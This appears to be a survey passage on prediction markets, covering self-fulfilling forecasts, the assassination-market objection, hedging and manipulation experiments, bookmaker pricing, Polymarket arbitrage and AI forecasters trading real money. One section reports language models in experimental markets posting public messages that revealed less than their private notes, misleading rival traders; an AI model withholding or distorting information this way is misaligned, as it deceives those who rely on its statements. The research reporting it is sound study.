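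A safer method is to train the predictor to treat people's reaction as given. It publishes a forecast, observes the resulting chance, and uses that as its next forecast. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 0.50 drifts down to 0.10, and one that starts at 0.70 drifts up to 0.90. The forecasts become honest, and the predictor never chooses a fixed point for its own benefit, but the bank's chance of failing can still depend on an arbitrary starting forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a prediction market ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence on the price.

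Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues describe officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above one-half. In their simplified example, distancing always prevents the wave and doing nothing always allows it, so every forecast turns out wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by making two forecasts, one for each policy. Both can be correct, since the forecast affects the number of cases only through the policy. A real forecast may also have changed the outcome in 2014, when it projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases if nobody intervened. Far fewer occurred, and the forecast may have helped bring about the response that contained the disease.

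An election can have more than one correct forecast, because voters may react to the forecast itself. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster who allows for these reactions can always find a forecast that comes true without changing the winner. But another forecast may also come true while making the other candidate win, so a pollster whose forecast was correct could still have changed who won.

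### The assassination-market objection

The best-known objection to prediction markets is that they could reward murder. If a contract that pays $1 on a politician's death costs 1 cent, someone who buys it and arranges the death makes 99 cents per contract. A trader on the other side makes only 1 cent per contract if the politician survives, so he has little reason to protect him. In July 2003 the US Department of Defense publicised a planned Policy Analysis Market and suggested that its topics might include terrorist attacks. Critics called it a "terrorism futures market", and the Pentagon quickly cancelled it.

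Defenders of prediction markets reply that ordinary financial markets already reward harm. A chief executive could bet against her own company and then ruin it, or someone could bet against an aircraft maker and sabotage its only prototype. According to *What are prediction markets?*, they argue that such crimes are rare because the law deters them. A commenter on *Small-Game Fallacies: A Problem for Prediction Markets* pointed to the life settlement market, where investors already buy strangers' life insurance policies and profit more if those people die sooner.

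These replies show that the incentive isn't unique to prediction markets, but they are strongest when the authorities can identify the bettor. An anonymous market with large stakes would remove much of that protection. Small stakes also discourage serious crimes, because few people would risk a life sentence for the $6,600 that the market in the earlier example could pay. The incentive is more worrying for acts that are easy, hard to detect and barely illegal, such as delaying a product or changing a planned speech, because a few hundred dollars might be enough to motivate them.

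## Laboratory and field experiments on hedging and manipulation

In theory, a risk-averse forecaster with a financial stake in an event should shift her forecast as insurance. If a trader pushes a market price away from the truth, the price should also move back, because other people can profit by correcting it. Both predictions assume that people notice these opportunities and act on them. Experimenters can test this by giving some forecasters a stake in the event, or by manipulating prices in some markets, and comparing them with forecasters or markets they leave alone.

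### Do people use forecasts as insurance?

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, ran experiments with 282 students in London and Copenhagen. In London, 60 students played a trust game. The first player could end the game with 10 points for each player, or trust the second player, who then chose between 14 points each and a split of 17 for himself and 7 for her. Every student made a decision for each role. They also guessed how many of the nine others in their session would repay trust, for a Brier-style reward of up to 15 points. A first player who trusts can insure herself by guessing low, because if few people repay trust, she does badly in the game but well on the guess.

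Half of the students earned 50p a point for both the game and the guess. For the other half, the computer chose one of the two at random and paid £1 a point for it. This removed the chance to hedge, since a good guess could no longer make up for a bad result in the game. If students hedged, the first group would trust more often or guess lower than the second. But 16 of 30 students trusted in the first group and 17 of 30 in the second, and the average guesses of those who trusted were 6.13 and 6.18. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards.

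The first version of the study, *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (2008), contained only this game and a similar investment task, and concluded that hedging was not a serious concern. But the game gave people little reason to hedge. Someone with typical risk aversion would hedge only if she expected slightly less than half of the others to repay trust.

The Copenhagen game made hedging much more attractive. Two students each choose X or Y, and they earn points only if their choices differ: 16 for the one who chose X and 14 for the one who chose Y. Each also guesses the other's choice. A fully confident guess pays 15 points if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. A student paid for both tasks can therefore earn:

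| Her choice and her guess | Partner chooses X | Partner chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses X, guesses Y | 0 | 31 |
| Chooses Y, guesses X | 29 | 0 |
| Chooses X, guesses X | 15 | 16 |
| Chooses Y, guesses Y | 14 | 15 |

Each point was worth about $1.17. If the partner is equally likely to choose either letter, choosing X and guessing X pays 15.5 points on average. Gambling on 31 points or nothing pays the same average, so hedging does not reduce the player's expected payoff.

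Thirteen of the 40 students who were paid for both tasks (32.5 percent) chose one of the two safe combinations with full confidence, compared with 12 of the 74 who were paid for only one randomly chosen task (16.2 percent). The difference is borderline statistically significant, but the questionnaires make it more convincing, because 15 of the 40 students explained how to hedge, compared with 2 of the 74.

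The chance to hedge also affected students who didn't use it. Some of them thought it obvious that their partner would choose X and guess X, so they chose Y and guessed X, hoping for 29 points. An experimenter who looked only for hedgers would miss these students.

Even when students were paid for only one task, picked at random, some still made choices that looked safe. Some had no idea what their partner would do and answered at random, and a few wanted to guarantee being right in at least one task, which gave them a known 50 percent chance of winning something. In another version, Blanco and colleagues added a safe option to the guess, and hedging almost disappeared, even though the safe option was worse than hedging. People seem to take the first protection they notice, so it is hard to predict from a formula who will hedge.

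### A side stake on the roll of two dice

Armantier and Treich tested side stakes more directly in Burkina Faso in 2009, with 301 current and former university students. Each student gave forecasts for 30 events, such as two ten-sided dice producing a number from 1 to 25. The true chances ranged from 3 to 90 percent, so the experimenters could measure how far each report was from the truth. They assigned the students at random to sessions with seven different payment rules and paid each student for one randomly chosen event:

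| Payment rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Brier reward of up to 4,000 francs (about $9) | Reports pulled towards 0.50 |
| The same, plus a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happens | Significantly lower reports |
| The same, plus 2,000 francs to keep or bet on the event, at two or four times the stake | Larger distortions on events that students bet more on |
| Brier reward of up to 40,000 francs (about $88) | Larger distortions |
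| Imaginary reward of up to 40,000 francs, with a flat fee of 3,000 | Smaller distortions but noisier reports |

The bonuses lowered reports, as the hedging formula predicts, but not always by the predicted amount. In theory, however, the 2,000-franc bonus makes reports more accurate for events with a chance of 25 percent or less, because it offsets the usual pull towards 0.50. With this bonus, a student who honestly reports 0.25 receives 3,750 francs whether or not the event happens, so she has no risk to hedge.

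The experiments are consistent with each other if hedging depends on how visible and how large the side stake is. In Burkina Faso, the bonus was a separate payment worth half or twice the maximum reward for accuracy. In the London game, the risk was harder to see and insuring against it achieved little. Blanco and colleagues also cite a 2007 study of laboratory asset markets, in which traders who owned the asset predicted its price about as accurately as observers who didn't.

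The largest reward for accuracy in Burkina Faso was slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary, and it increased the distortion. An employer therefore can't assume that paying more for accuracy will make a cautious forecaster more honest. Paying at random for either the forecast or the other task works better, but only if the employer controls both payments, which she can't do when the forecaster has a bet with somebody else.

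### Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published a laboratory test of price manipulation. Traders with private clues bought and sold an asset, and the experimenters paid some of them extra according to the median price. These manipulators offered to pay more, but the other traders compensated by changing the prices they would accept or offer, and the market was about as accurate as it was without manipulators. The result fits Hanson and Oprea's argument that traders who expect manipulation can offset it.

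In the markets run by Deck and colleagues, well-funded manipulators misled people, probably because the manipulators cared only about the price. Honest traders can stop such a manipulator only if they have enough money to take the other side of his trades.

*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports that the loss of trust also did harm when manipulators were present, because managers made too little use of the information that prices still contained.

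Laboratory prediction markets are small and artificial. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, point out that the traders are usually students given simplified clues about abstract questions, such as how many balls are in an urn. Most studies can also run only a few markets, and the trades within each market aren't independent evidence because traders react to each other.

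### Temporary bets at the racetrack

The economist Colin Camerer tested manipulation at real racetracks in a study published in 1998. American tracks use pari-mutuel betting, in which the winners share the money everyone has bet, so a large bet on a horse immediately shortens its odds. Camerer found pairs of horses with similar odds, bet $500 or $1,000 on one horse chosen at random, and cancelled the bet before the race. Other bettors would back the same horse if they thought the money came from someone with inside knowledge, or bet on other horses if they thought the odds were now too short.

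On average, they did neither to any clear extent. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, Camerer cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. But cancelling bets removes their direct effect on the odds, so the experiment shows only that the bets had no lasting influence on other people, not how long the odds would have stayed wrong if he had left the money in.

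During the 2000 US presidential campaign, Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two related markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange, and left their money in. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier level. This result, together with a century of failed attempts by political campaigns and others to push election odds, became the standard evidence that the effects of manipulation on prices don't last.

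### Random pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on a much larger scale on Manifold, a website where users create prediction markets on almost any subject. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they selected 817 yes-or-no markets and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. In one group they bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought "no" until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

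Manifold's users traded in a currency called mana, which they could buy with dollars but redeem only as donations to charity. At 100 mana to the dollar, each push cost at most $2. The site had about 10,000 active users, and an average of 27 people had traded in each market before the push. Its prices were well calibrated, and Rasooly and Rozzi consider their accuracy comparable to that of traditional prediction markets.

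The two opposite pushes created a gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered markets. More than half of it was still there two months later:

| Time since the push | Average gap | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 100 percent |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75 percent |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69 percent |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56 percent |

Forty-six of the markets had closed with a known result by day 60, and no early bet could have affected those results. In the other markets, 59 percent of the gap remained.

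Busier markets recovered faster. After a week, other traders had undone the following share of the push:

| Feature of the market | Markets with more of it | Markets with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51 percent | 19 percent |
| Number of traders | 33 percent | 17 percent |
| Total trading so far | 31 percent | 19 percent |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47 percent (yes) | 23 percent (no) |

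Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the difference for total trading could easily be due to chance. The experimenters also randomized which markets they pushed but not how busy each market was, so having more traders may not itself protect a market. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63 percent of the push remained after a week.

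### Why nobody corrected the price

Traders' disagreement and dislike of risk partly explain why a manipulated price doesn't fully recover. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. After someone pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.55, the optimists hold fewer "yes" contracts and the pessimists buy more "no" contracts, so the price falls. But each trader stops when a larger bet would be too risky, and only about 40 percent of the push disappears. The price recovers more when there are more traders, because they bring more money. It recovers less if traders treat the new price as evidence, and not at all if they adopt it as their own belief.

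The profit from correcting a small push was also tiny. Suppose the right price was 0.50 and the experimenters spent the full $2 to move the market price to 0.55. They would have bought about 3.8 contracts at an average of 52.5 cents. Someone who reversed the whole push would expect to make 2.5 cents on each contract, or about 10 cents in total, and would collect it only after the result was known. Automated programs that look for mispriced contracts do much of the trading on Manifold, but even a program needs fairly good evidence that 0.50 is right before it bets on the difference.

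In late 2024 Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi ran a follow-up experiment in which they pushed 110 of these markets up or down by 4 points. They spent an average of $15.72 per market and at most $175. Other traders again undid a substantial part of the push, but prices in the raised group stayed above those in the lowered group throughout. Manifold closed these markets in February 2025, so the experiment has complete data for only six days. By the same reasoning as before, correcting an average push from a starting price of 0.50 was worth about 60 cents.

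These results qualify the older finding. Fifteen bets are too few to detect a modest effect lasting weeks, because news moves prices in the meantime. In the Manifold study, which had 817 markets, the standard error (a measure of how much chance could affect the result) was 1.35 points after 60 days. With only 15 equally noisy markets, it would have been about 10 points, almost twice the size of the effect. Rhode and Strumpf's bets were also all in two linked markets, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of the bets from that of the campaign.

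The older experiments also took place in markets where prices should recover fastest. A presidential election attracts many traders and a steady supply of polls, and racetrack bettors who see similar races every day probably agree on what the odds should be. Fast recovery therefore seems a reasonable expectation for a busy market on a well-studied question, but much less so for the thousands of small markets whose prices may be the only published forecast of an event.

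A small error that lasts may still do little harm, since a price that is 5 points too high adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier penalty. The error matters more when someone will act if the price passes a threshold, or when a manipulator can push the price repeatedly. The experiment didn't test repeated pushes, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effects of their pushes lasted partly because the resulting prices looked plausible.

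### Markets of AI traders

Experimenters can run thousands of markets cheaply with AI programs as traders, but the programs have no money of their own to lose. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had language models trade in 1,772 markets that used a market scoring rule. Each market had three traders with private clues that together revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question, so each trader had to infer what the others knew from their trades.

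In the two easier kinds of puzzle, the median market finished with almost 100 percent on the correct answer. This fell to 73 percent in a harder puzzle and to 50 percent in the hardest, where the price was uninformative. The hardest puzzle resembles the old riddle in which people can see whether the others' faces are dirty, but must work out whether their own is from what the others do. Human subjects also tend to fail when a problem needs more than about two steps of this reasoning.

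Galanis started the markets at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70, which is similar to letting a manipulator trade first. The starting price had no detectable effect on average, but it mattered in the hardest puzzle. This fits the evidence from human markets, because traders can correct a false price only if they can work out the right one. In the easier puzzles, the traders had all the information they needed between them, unlike traders in a market on a distant election.

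More capable models made larger profits, but each earned less when the other models in its market were also more capable. They improved accuracy mainly by preventing the worst failures, in which the price ended close to certainty on the wrong answer. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These newer models did better than the earlier ones in the three easier puzzles. In the hardest puzzle they failed about as often, but they tended to leave the price near 0.50 instead of close to certainty on the wrong answer. An outsider has much less to gain by betting against a price near 0.50.

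The models could also mislead each other by posting public messages. In 99 percent of markets, they revealed less in public than they wrote in their private notes. They became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible last rounds of a market, even in nine-round markets, where trading continued after rounds 3 and 6. Galanis takes this as a sign that they were following a familiar pattern and not carrying out a plan. Neither instructions to think ahead nor information about what had worked in earlier markets affected accuracy.

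### Simulated bettors with very large budgets

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election betting market that would be too expensive to test with real money. Their bettors are simple formulas, not language models. Most have between $100 and $1,000 to bet, and one "whale" has far more money and a mistaken estimate of the odds. In every round, each ordinary bettor combines a noisy reading of how the election really stands with its previous estimate and calculates how much to bet.

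The whale moves the price temporarily. The shift is proportional to the whale's share of all the money in the market multiplied by the error in its estimate. The shift lasts longer if the other bettors learn slowly or copy the market price.

Prices recover in this simulation partly because Smart and colleagues built it to include regular readings of the truth, which keep pulling the ordinary bettors back towards the right price. Most Manifold markets had nothing comparable, and more than half of the push remained after two months. The closest equivalent was in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could look up another forecast. About twice as much of the push disappeared within a week in these markets as in the rest. How long a false price lasts seems to depend heavily on whether traders have another source of information.

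Smart and colleagues suggest considering limits on the size of trades or on each bettor's total budget. Such limits would restrain a trader betting very large sums in a large election market but wouldn't have prevented the $2 trades that moved prices on Manifold.

### Larger stakes and control over the event

Random assignment lets researchers identify what caused a change. Historians know that people tried to manipulate betting on the 1999 Berlin state election, but they can't observe what the prices would have been otherwise. In the Manifold experiment, the markets whose prices were pushed in the opposite direction, or not at all, provide that comparison. The dice experiment in Burkina Faso allows a similar comparison of forecasts, since everyone faced the same known chances and only the payments differed.

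But the stakes in these experiments were small by the standards of today's markets. The largest real-money push on Manifold cost $175, while Smart and colleagues cite a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump on Polymarket in 2024. It isn't obvious what a small push implies about one that large. A bigger pricing error offers more profit to anyone who corrects it, but correcting it also takes more money, and other traders may assume that someone who bets so much knows something.

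The experiments also did not test bettors who can change the result. The students in Burkina Faso could not load the dice, Camerer could not influence the horses, and Rasooly and Rozzi deliberately left out markets that didn't depend on an outside event.

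## Profits made against bookmakers and betting exchanges

Bookmakers and betting exchanges handle far larger sums than the experiments did. Their records show how often their prices were wrong and how much of the error a bettor could turn into profit.

### Bookmakers who price to their customers' habits

A bookmaker's odds may differ from his best forecast, because he earns money from the bets people place and not from accuracy. Many people believe he sets the odds to attract equal sums on both sides, so that the losers pay the winners and he keeps a commission whatever happens. *How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2002) tested this with about 20,000 picks that 285 people made in an online bookmaker's contest during the 2001–02 National Football League (NFL) season.

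The usual NFL bet is on whether a team will beat a point spread. If the home team is favoured by 3.5 points, a bet on it pays only if it wins by 4 or more. The bettor risks $110 to win $100, so she breaks even if she wins 110/210 of her bets, or 52.4 percent.

The bookmaker did not balance the two sides. In almost half of the games, at least two-thirds of the picks were on one team. When the home team was the underdog, an average of two-thirds were on the visitors. Levitt argues that bookmakers do this on purpose, because they know that bettors like favourites. If p is the chance that the favourite beats the spread and f is the share of bets on the favourite, the share of bets that lose is

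f(1 − p) + p(1 − f).

The bookmaker collects $110 from each losing bet and pays $100 on each winning one. If two-thirds of his customers back the favourite at any of these spreads, the average results are:

| Chance that the favourite beats the spread | Bookmaker's profit per bet | Result of a $110 bet on the favourite | Result of a $110 bet on the underdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | −$5.00 | −$5.00 |
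| 0.48 | $6.40 | −$9.20 | −$0.80 |
| 0.46 | $7.80 | −$13.40 | +$3.40 |

The bookmaker earns more at 0.48 than with a fair spread, and nobody can profit by always backing underdogs. At 0.46 that strategy would be profitable, and people who noticed would bet as much as he let them. AcaWiki's *Why are Gambling Markets Organised So Differently from Financial Markets?*, which summarises the version of the study Levitt published in 2004, reports that the bookmaker's gross profit was 6.16 percent, compared with 5.0 percent if he had balanced the bets.

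Real spreads seem close to the point where bettors can exploit them. *who exactly are those silly academics* (2012) quotes an article in which Stephen Dubner and Steven Levitt calculated that betting on every home underdog over two decades would have won about 53 percent of the time. That is a profit of about 1.2 percent of the money staked.

The contest is weaker evidence than real bets would be, because entrants paid $250 for a chance at prizes and staked nothing on individual games. Levitt also concedes that bettors with large sums may have backed the teams the entrants neglected. He found little sign that anyone could beat the spread, since the entrants' results looked like coin tosses and past success did not predict future success. But each entrant made at most 85 picks. Over that many picks, luck typically moves a win rate by about 5 percentage points, so a few bettors with a true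 win rate of 55 percent would be hard to detect.

Whelan and Hegarty (2026), in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, studied 150,000 bets on soccer matches and found that bets on unlikely winners lost much more per dollar than bets on favourites. They attribute this to disagreement among bettors. In their example, Manchester City has an 80 percent chance of beating Burnley, and each team has supporters who overrate its chances by ten percentage points. A City supporter will pay up to 90 cents for a contract worth 80 cents, losing up to 11 percent on average. A Burnley supporter will pay up to 30 cents for a contract worth 20 cents, losing up to a third on average.

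They found no such pattern in Asian handicap bets on the same matches. These bets give the weaker team a head start in goals and attract customers who compare odds closely. Someone who wants a forecast should therefore prefer odds from a competitive market, since an ordinary bookmaker's odds on a longshot probably overstate its chance of winning.

### Betting where one bookmaker strays from the rest

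A bookmaker may also offer generous odds to attract customers, or to reduce his exposure to one result. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, looked for such offers without forecasting any matches themselves. They used the average odds of up to 32 bookmakers as their forecast. Over 479,440 soccer matches, this was very accurate once they subtracted 3 to 6 percentage points, mostly for the bookmakers' margin. They then bet whenever

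best odds > 1/(1/average odds − 0.05),

where the odds are the total payout per dollar staked. If the average is 2.00, the rule requires odds above 1/0.45, or 2.22. For a home win at that average, the data imply a real chance of about 0.466, so a dollar staked at 2.25 returns $1.05 on average.

| Test | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with final odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5 percent |
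| Simulation with odds from one to five hours before the match, 2015–2016 | 6,994 | 9.9 percent |
| Live odds with imaginary money, 2016 | 407 | 5.5 percent |
| Live odds with real money, 2016 | 265 | 8.5 percent |

The real bets made $957.50, which is weak evidence by itself because random betting would have matched the combined result of the two live tests about one time in 11. The simulations are much stronger evidence. Over the ten years, the strategy returned 3.5 percent while random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3 percent, and luck could hardly explain the difference. Kaunitz and colleagues chose the 0.05 in their rule by trying several values on the ten-year data, which inflates the 3.5 percent, but the six-month data came later and so could not have influenced that choice.

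The simulations also assume that every bet was available. In live use, about 30 percent of the odds on the researchers' screen had already changed at the bookmaker's own site. The simulated strategy stayed profitable when the researchers discarded 30 percent of the matches at random, but the best odds may disappear first.

A few months after the real betting began, bookmakers started to restrict the accounts. They inspected some bets by hand, and often refused the standard $50 stake or offered to take less. One limit was $1.25, on which an 8.5 percent return is 11 cents. The researchers gave up. They call the market rigged, and want governments to make bookmakers either admit that they ban winners or stop doing it. Limiting accounts protects a bookmaker against adverse selection, because he can see which customers keep finding wrong odds even if he doesn't know which odds are wrong.

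### Profiting with a worse model

The average forecast of 32 bookmakers is very good, but *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) shows that a bettor can profit even with a worse forecast than the bookmaker's. Suppose an event has a 0.60 chance, the bookmaker prices it at 0.50 and the bettor believes 0.90. Her error is three times the bookmaker's, but she buys at 0.50 and makes 20 percent on average. As long as she picks the right side, her average profit depends on how wrong the price is, regardless of the error in her own forecast.

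A bettor chooses the wrong side only if the bookmaker's price lies between her estimate and the truth. If all three numbers were independent random draws from the same range, each would be equally likely to be the middle one, so she would choose the right side two times in three, even though her forecasts would be no better than the bookmaker's. She has this advantage because the bookmaker has to quote a price before she decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

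A bettor gains nothing if she makes the same mistakes as the bookmaker. Suppose an event has a 0.50 chance of happening, and the bookmaker charges 0.30 for a bet that pays 1 if it does. A bettor who also believes the chance is 0.30 has no reason to bet. One who believes it is 0.70 is just as wrong, but she buys at 0.30 and makes an average profit of 67 percent.

A bettor with a bad model can still ruin herself by betting too much. The Kelly criterion, a popular rule, sets the stake at which capital would grow fastest if the bettor's probabilities were right. At a price of 0.50, a bettor who follows it and believes the probability of winning is 0.90 stakes 80 percent of her capital. She multiplies her capital by 1.8 when she wins and by 0.2 when she loses. If she wins 60 percent of her bets, her capital shrinks by about a quarter per bet over a long series. Small fixed stakes would have earned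 her an average profit of 20 percent of the amount staked. Hubáček and Šír show that full Kelly betting makes money in the long run only if the bettor's model is more accurate than the market.

Researchers tested a neural network on 9,093 professional basketball games, rewarding it both for being right and for disagreeing with the bookmakers. The most profitable version picked the winner 67 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the bookmakers. Its bets returned about 1.7 percent when they were sized to balance expected profit against risk. Without the reward for disagreeing, the return was 0.4 percent, and with the largest reward the bets lost money.

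These gains are fragile. Every version lost money when the same amount was staked on every bet, and the researchers identified the best version only after seeing its profits. Their margin of error covers differences between ten training runs on the same games, but not luck in the games themselves. The argument that a worse model can profit is sound, but this test is only modest evidence that someone could make a living from it.

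### Arbitrage with three exclusive outcomes

An exchange matches customers with each other, so it has less reason than a bookmaker to turn winners away. Whelan found that people on the Betfair exchange who accepted offers on favourites late in a match made profits, while bets on outsiders lost heavily.

Other traders don't need an opinion on who will win the match. On Polymarket, each outcome of an event has its own order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Different people set the prices in different order books, so the prices can conflict in the way the Dutch book theorem describes.

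Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win an election. A "yes" contract on a candidate pays $1 if that candidate wins, and a "no" contract pays $1 if he loses. Two packages of contracts then always pay the same:

| Winner | "No" on A plus "no" on B | $1 plus "yes" on C |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0 + $1 = $1 | $1 + $0 = $1 |
| B | $1 + $0 = $1 | $1 + $0 = $1 |
| C | $1 + $1 = $2 | $1 + $1 = $2 |

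If the "yes" contracts on candidates A, B and C cost $0.45, $0.40 and $0.20, the prices add up to $1.05 instead of $1. "No" then costs $0.55 on A and $0.60 on B, and a trader buys both for $1.15. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket tool that immediately exchanges these two contracts for $1 and a "yes" contract on C. She sells that contract for $0.20, making $0.05 before anyone votes. With more candidates, the tool exchanges "no" contracts on any k of them for k − 1 dollars and a "yes" contract on each of the others.

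Without the tool, she could buy all three "no" contracts for $1.95 and wait for two of them to pay $1 each. She would make the same 5 cents, but her $1.95 would be tied up until the result was official. The tool doesn't work in reverse, so if the "yes" prices add up to only $0.95, she has to buy all three "yes" contracts and wait.

Prices are wrong much more often in the direction where traders must wait to get their money back. In sampled hours of April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 cases in which the "yes" contracts were too cheap as a set, and only 36 that a trader could have exploited with the tool. Of the 624 gaps they timed, 366 stayed open for at least 50 minutes. This is consistent with traders correcting prices faster when they get their money back at once, though other differences between the two kinds of trade may also contribute.

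### How much arbitrageurs have made

Estimates of the total differ widely. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated $39.6 million in one year. Gebele and colleagues found $1.12 million over a longer period, of which $1.086 million came through the conversion tool and $32,283 from complete sets of contracts that pay off at settlement. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for conflicting "yes" and "no" prices within single markets on 173 basketball games. They found seven opportunities, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds.

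| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025 | Events listed up to December 2025 | February to March 2026 |
| What counts | One account's purchases within about half an hour that together lock in a profit | Purchases within about ten seconds before a conversion, or a complete set within ten minutes | Conflicting offers open at the same moment, with at least $10 available |
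| Result | $39.6 million | $1.12 million | $210, at up to $100 per opening |

Different definitions must account for most of the gap between the two large totals. When Gebele and colleagues applied their own criteria to the 12 months in which Saguillo and colleagues found $39.6 million, they found $291,424, less than 1 percent as much.

Under the looser definition, some risky bets look like arbitrage. A trader might buy "yes" at 0.40, see good news push the price to 0.70 twenty minutes later, and then buy "no" at 0.30. This locks in a 30-cent profit, but bad news would have cost him money. Saguillo and colleagues' method would seem to count this profit as arbitrage. The method also allows for traders who skip unlikely outcomes, by adding an estimated price for the missing contracts. These traders lose money if one of the skipped outcomes happens.

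About $10.6 million of their total comes from "yes" and "no" contracts on the same outcome. Gebele and colleagues leave these trades out because Polymarket treats an offer to buy "yes" at 0.60 as an offer to sell "no" at 0.40, so the two prices should never conflict. They found only 20 mismatches in a week of data with 308 million messages, and they attribute these to faults in the data feed.

This casts some doubt even on the seven basketball openings. Cheng and colleagues checked each market only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so a median life of 3.6 seconds is about the shortest they could record. Some of the openings may have closed sooner, and the researchers would have missed others. They also discarded 30 apparent openings that occurred after the final whistle, when the remaining offers were out of date and active traders had left.

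The $1.12 million is also inexact, because only $205,531 of it came from turning complete sets of "no" contracts straight into cash. The rest depends partly on estimated values for the "yes" contracts that traders received. Gebele and colleagues also excluded $381,748 that three accounts made in seven minutes, because it looked like a transfer between related people. Their figure still seems the better estimate of nearly riskless profit, though it misses anyone who traded more slowly. The $39.6 million is closer to what traders earned on positions they eventually hedged, even if they took a risk first.

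A few accounts made much of the money. The ten most profitable in Saguillo and colleagues' data earned about $8.2 million, and the top account made $2 million in 4,049 transactions. Competition has since reduced the median profit on a conversion from about $1 in the period up to July 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026.

### What keeps bettors from collecting

Cheng and colleagues also looked for conflicts between markets on the same game. If team A is the favourite, a trader can buy "A wins" and "A does not win by 2 or more". At least one of these contracts always pays $1, so the trader is sure to profit if the pair costs less than $1. Both pay if A wins by exactly one point, but this never happened in the 290 openings they found. Most openings came in the last minutes of games, and the median return was 1 percent. At up to $100 per opening, the total profit would have been $560, or less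 than $2 each.

Several obstacles keep the profits from price errors small:

- The bookmaker's margin puts the bettor behind from the start. On an NFL spread it costs her 4.5 percent of each stake on average, so an error smaller than that earns her nothing.
- Fees can exceed the gain. Polymarket charged no trading fees in the markets that Saguillo and Cheng and their colleagues studied. A fee of 1 percent on each purchase would have removed nearly all of the typical return in the basketball markets.
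- Order books are often thin. In 77 percent of the 290 openings, the trader could not have spent even $100 at the quoted prices, and the average amount available was about 15 contracts.
- One purchase may succeed and the other fail, which leaves the trader with an ordinary bet.
- Money stays locked up until settlement. Exchanges can reduce this problem. Kalshi returns part of a trader's deposit when her positions offset each other, and Gebele and colleagues built a working prototype of the missing reverse conversion for Polymarket.
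- Bookmakers can refuse good customers or charge them more. Strumpf's *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* found that the larger illegal operations quoted different prices to different people, depending on how they had bet before.

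## AI forecasters that bet against markets

A program that forecasts better than the market price won't necessarily make money on an exchange. It also has to choose how much to bet on each event, and it pays the same fees and spreads as any other trader.

### How AI forecasts compare with market prices

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that the investment firm Bridgewater built. Several AI agents search the news independently and each estimate a probability. A supervising agent then tries to settle their disagreements, and a final formula moves the answer away from 0.50, because language models tend to hedge. The average Brier penalties on two sets of questions were:

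| Questions | Market price | AIA Forecaster | Blend of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from prediction markets | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |

In the first test, the AI could see the market price, and its penalty without the price was 0.085. Its lead in that test is based on only 76 questions. The second set covers 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, with five forecast dates for each, and there the market price clearly did better than the AI. A blend of the two that gave the AI about a third of the weight beat the price alone, so the AI's forecasts contained some information that traders had missed.

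By July 2026, a few models had become more accurate than the market price on a much larger sample. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compared 94,453 AI forecasts with the prices on Kalshi and Polymarket at the same moment. It tested 18 combinations of model and prompt. Five were more accurate than the market by more than chance would easily explain: Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their leads were small, at most 0.0076 on the Brier scale. Eleven were clearly less accurate than the market, and the other two were not clearly better or worse.

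### Trading with real money

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes without human help. They could not put more than 15 percent of their money into one market. From 9 February they also traded on Polymarket. They all lost money on Kalshi:

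| Model | Kalshi, 57 days | Polymarket, four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0 percent | −0.1 percent |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | −20.0 percent | −1.9 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5 percent | −0.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9 percent | −2.7 percent |
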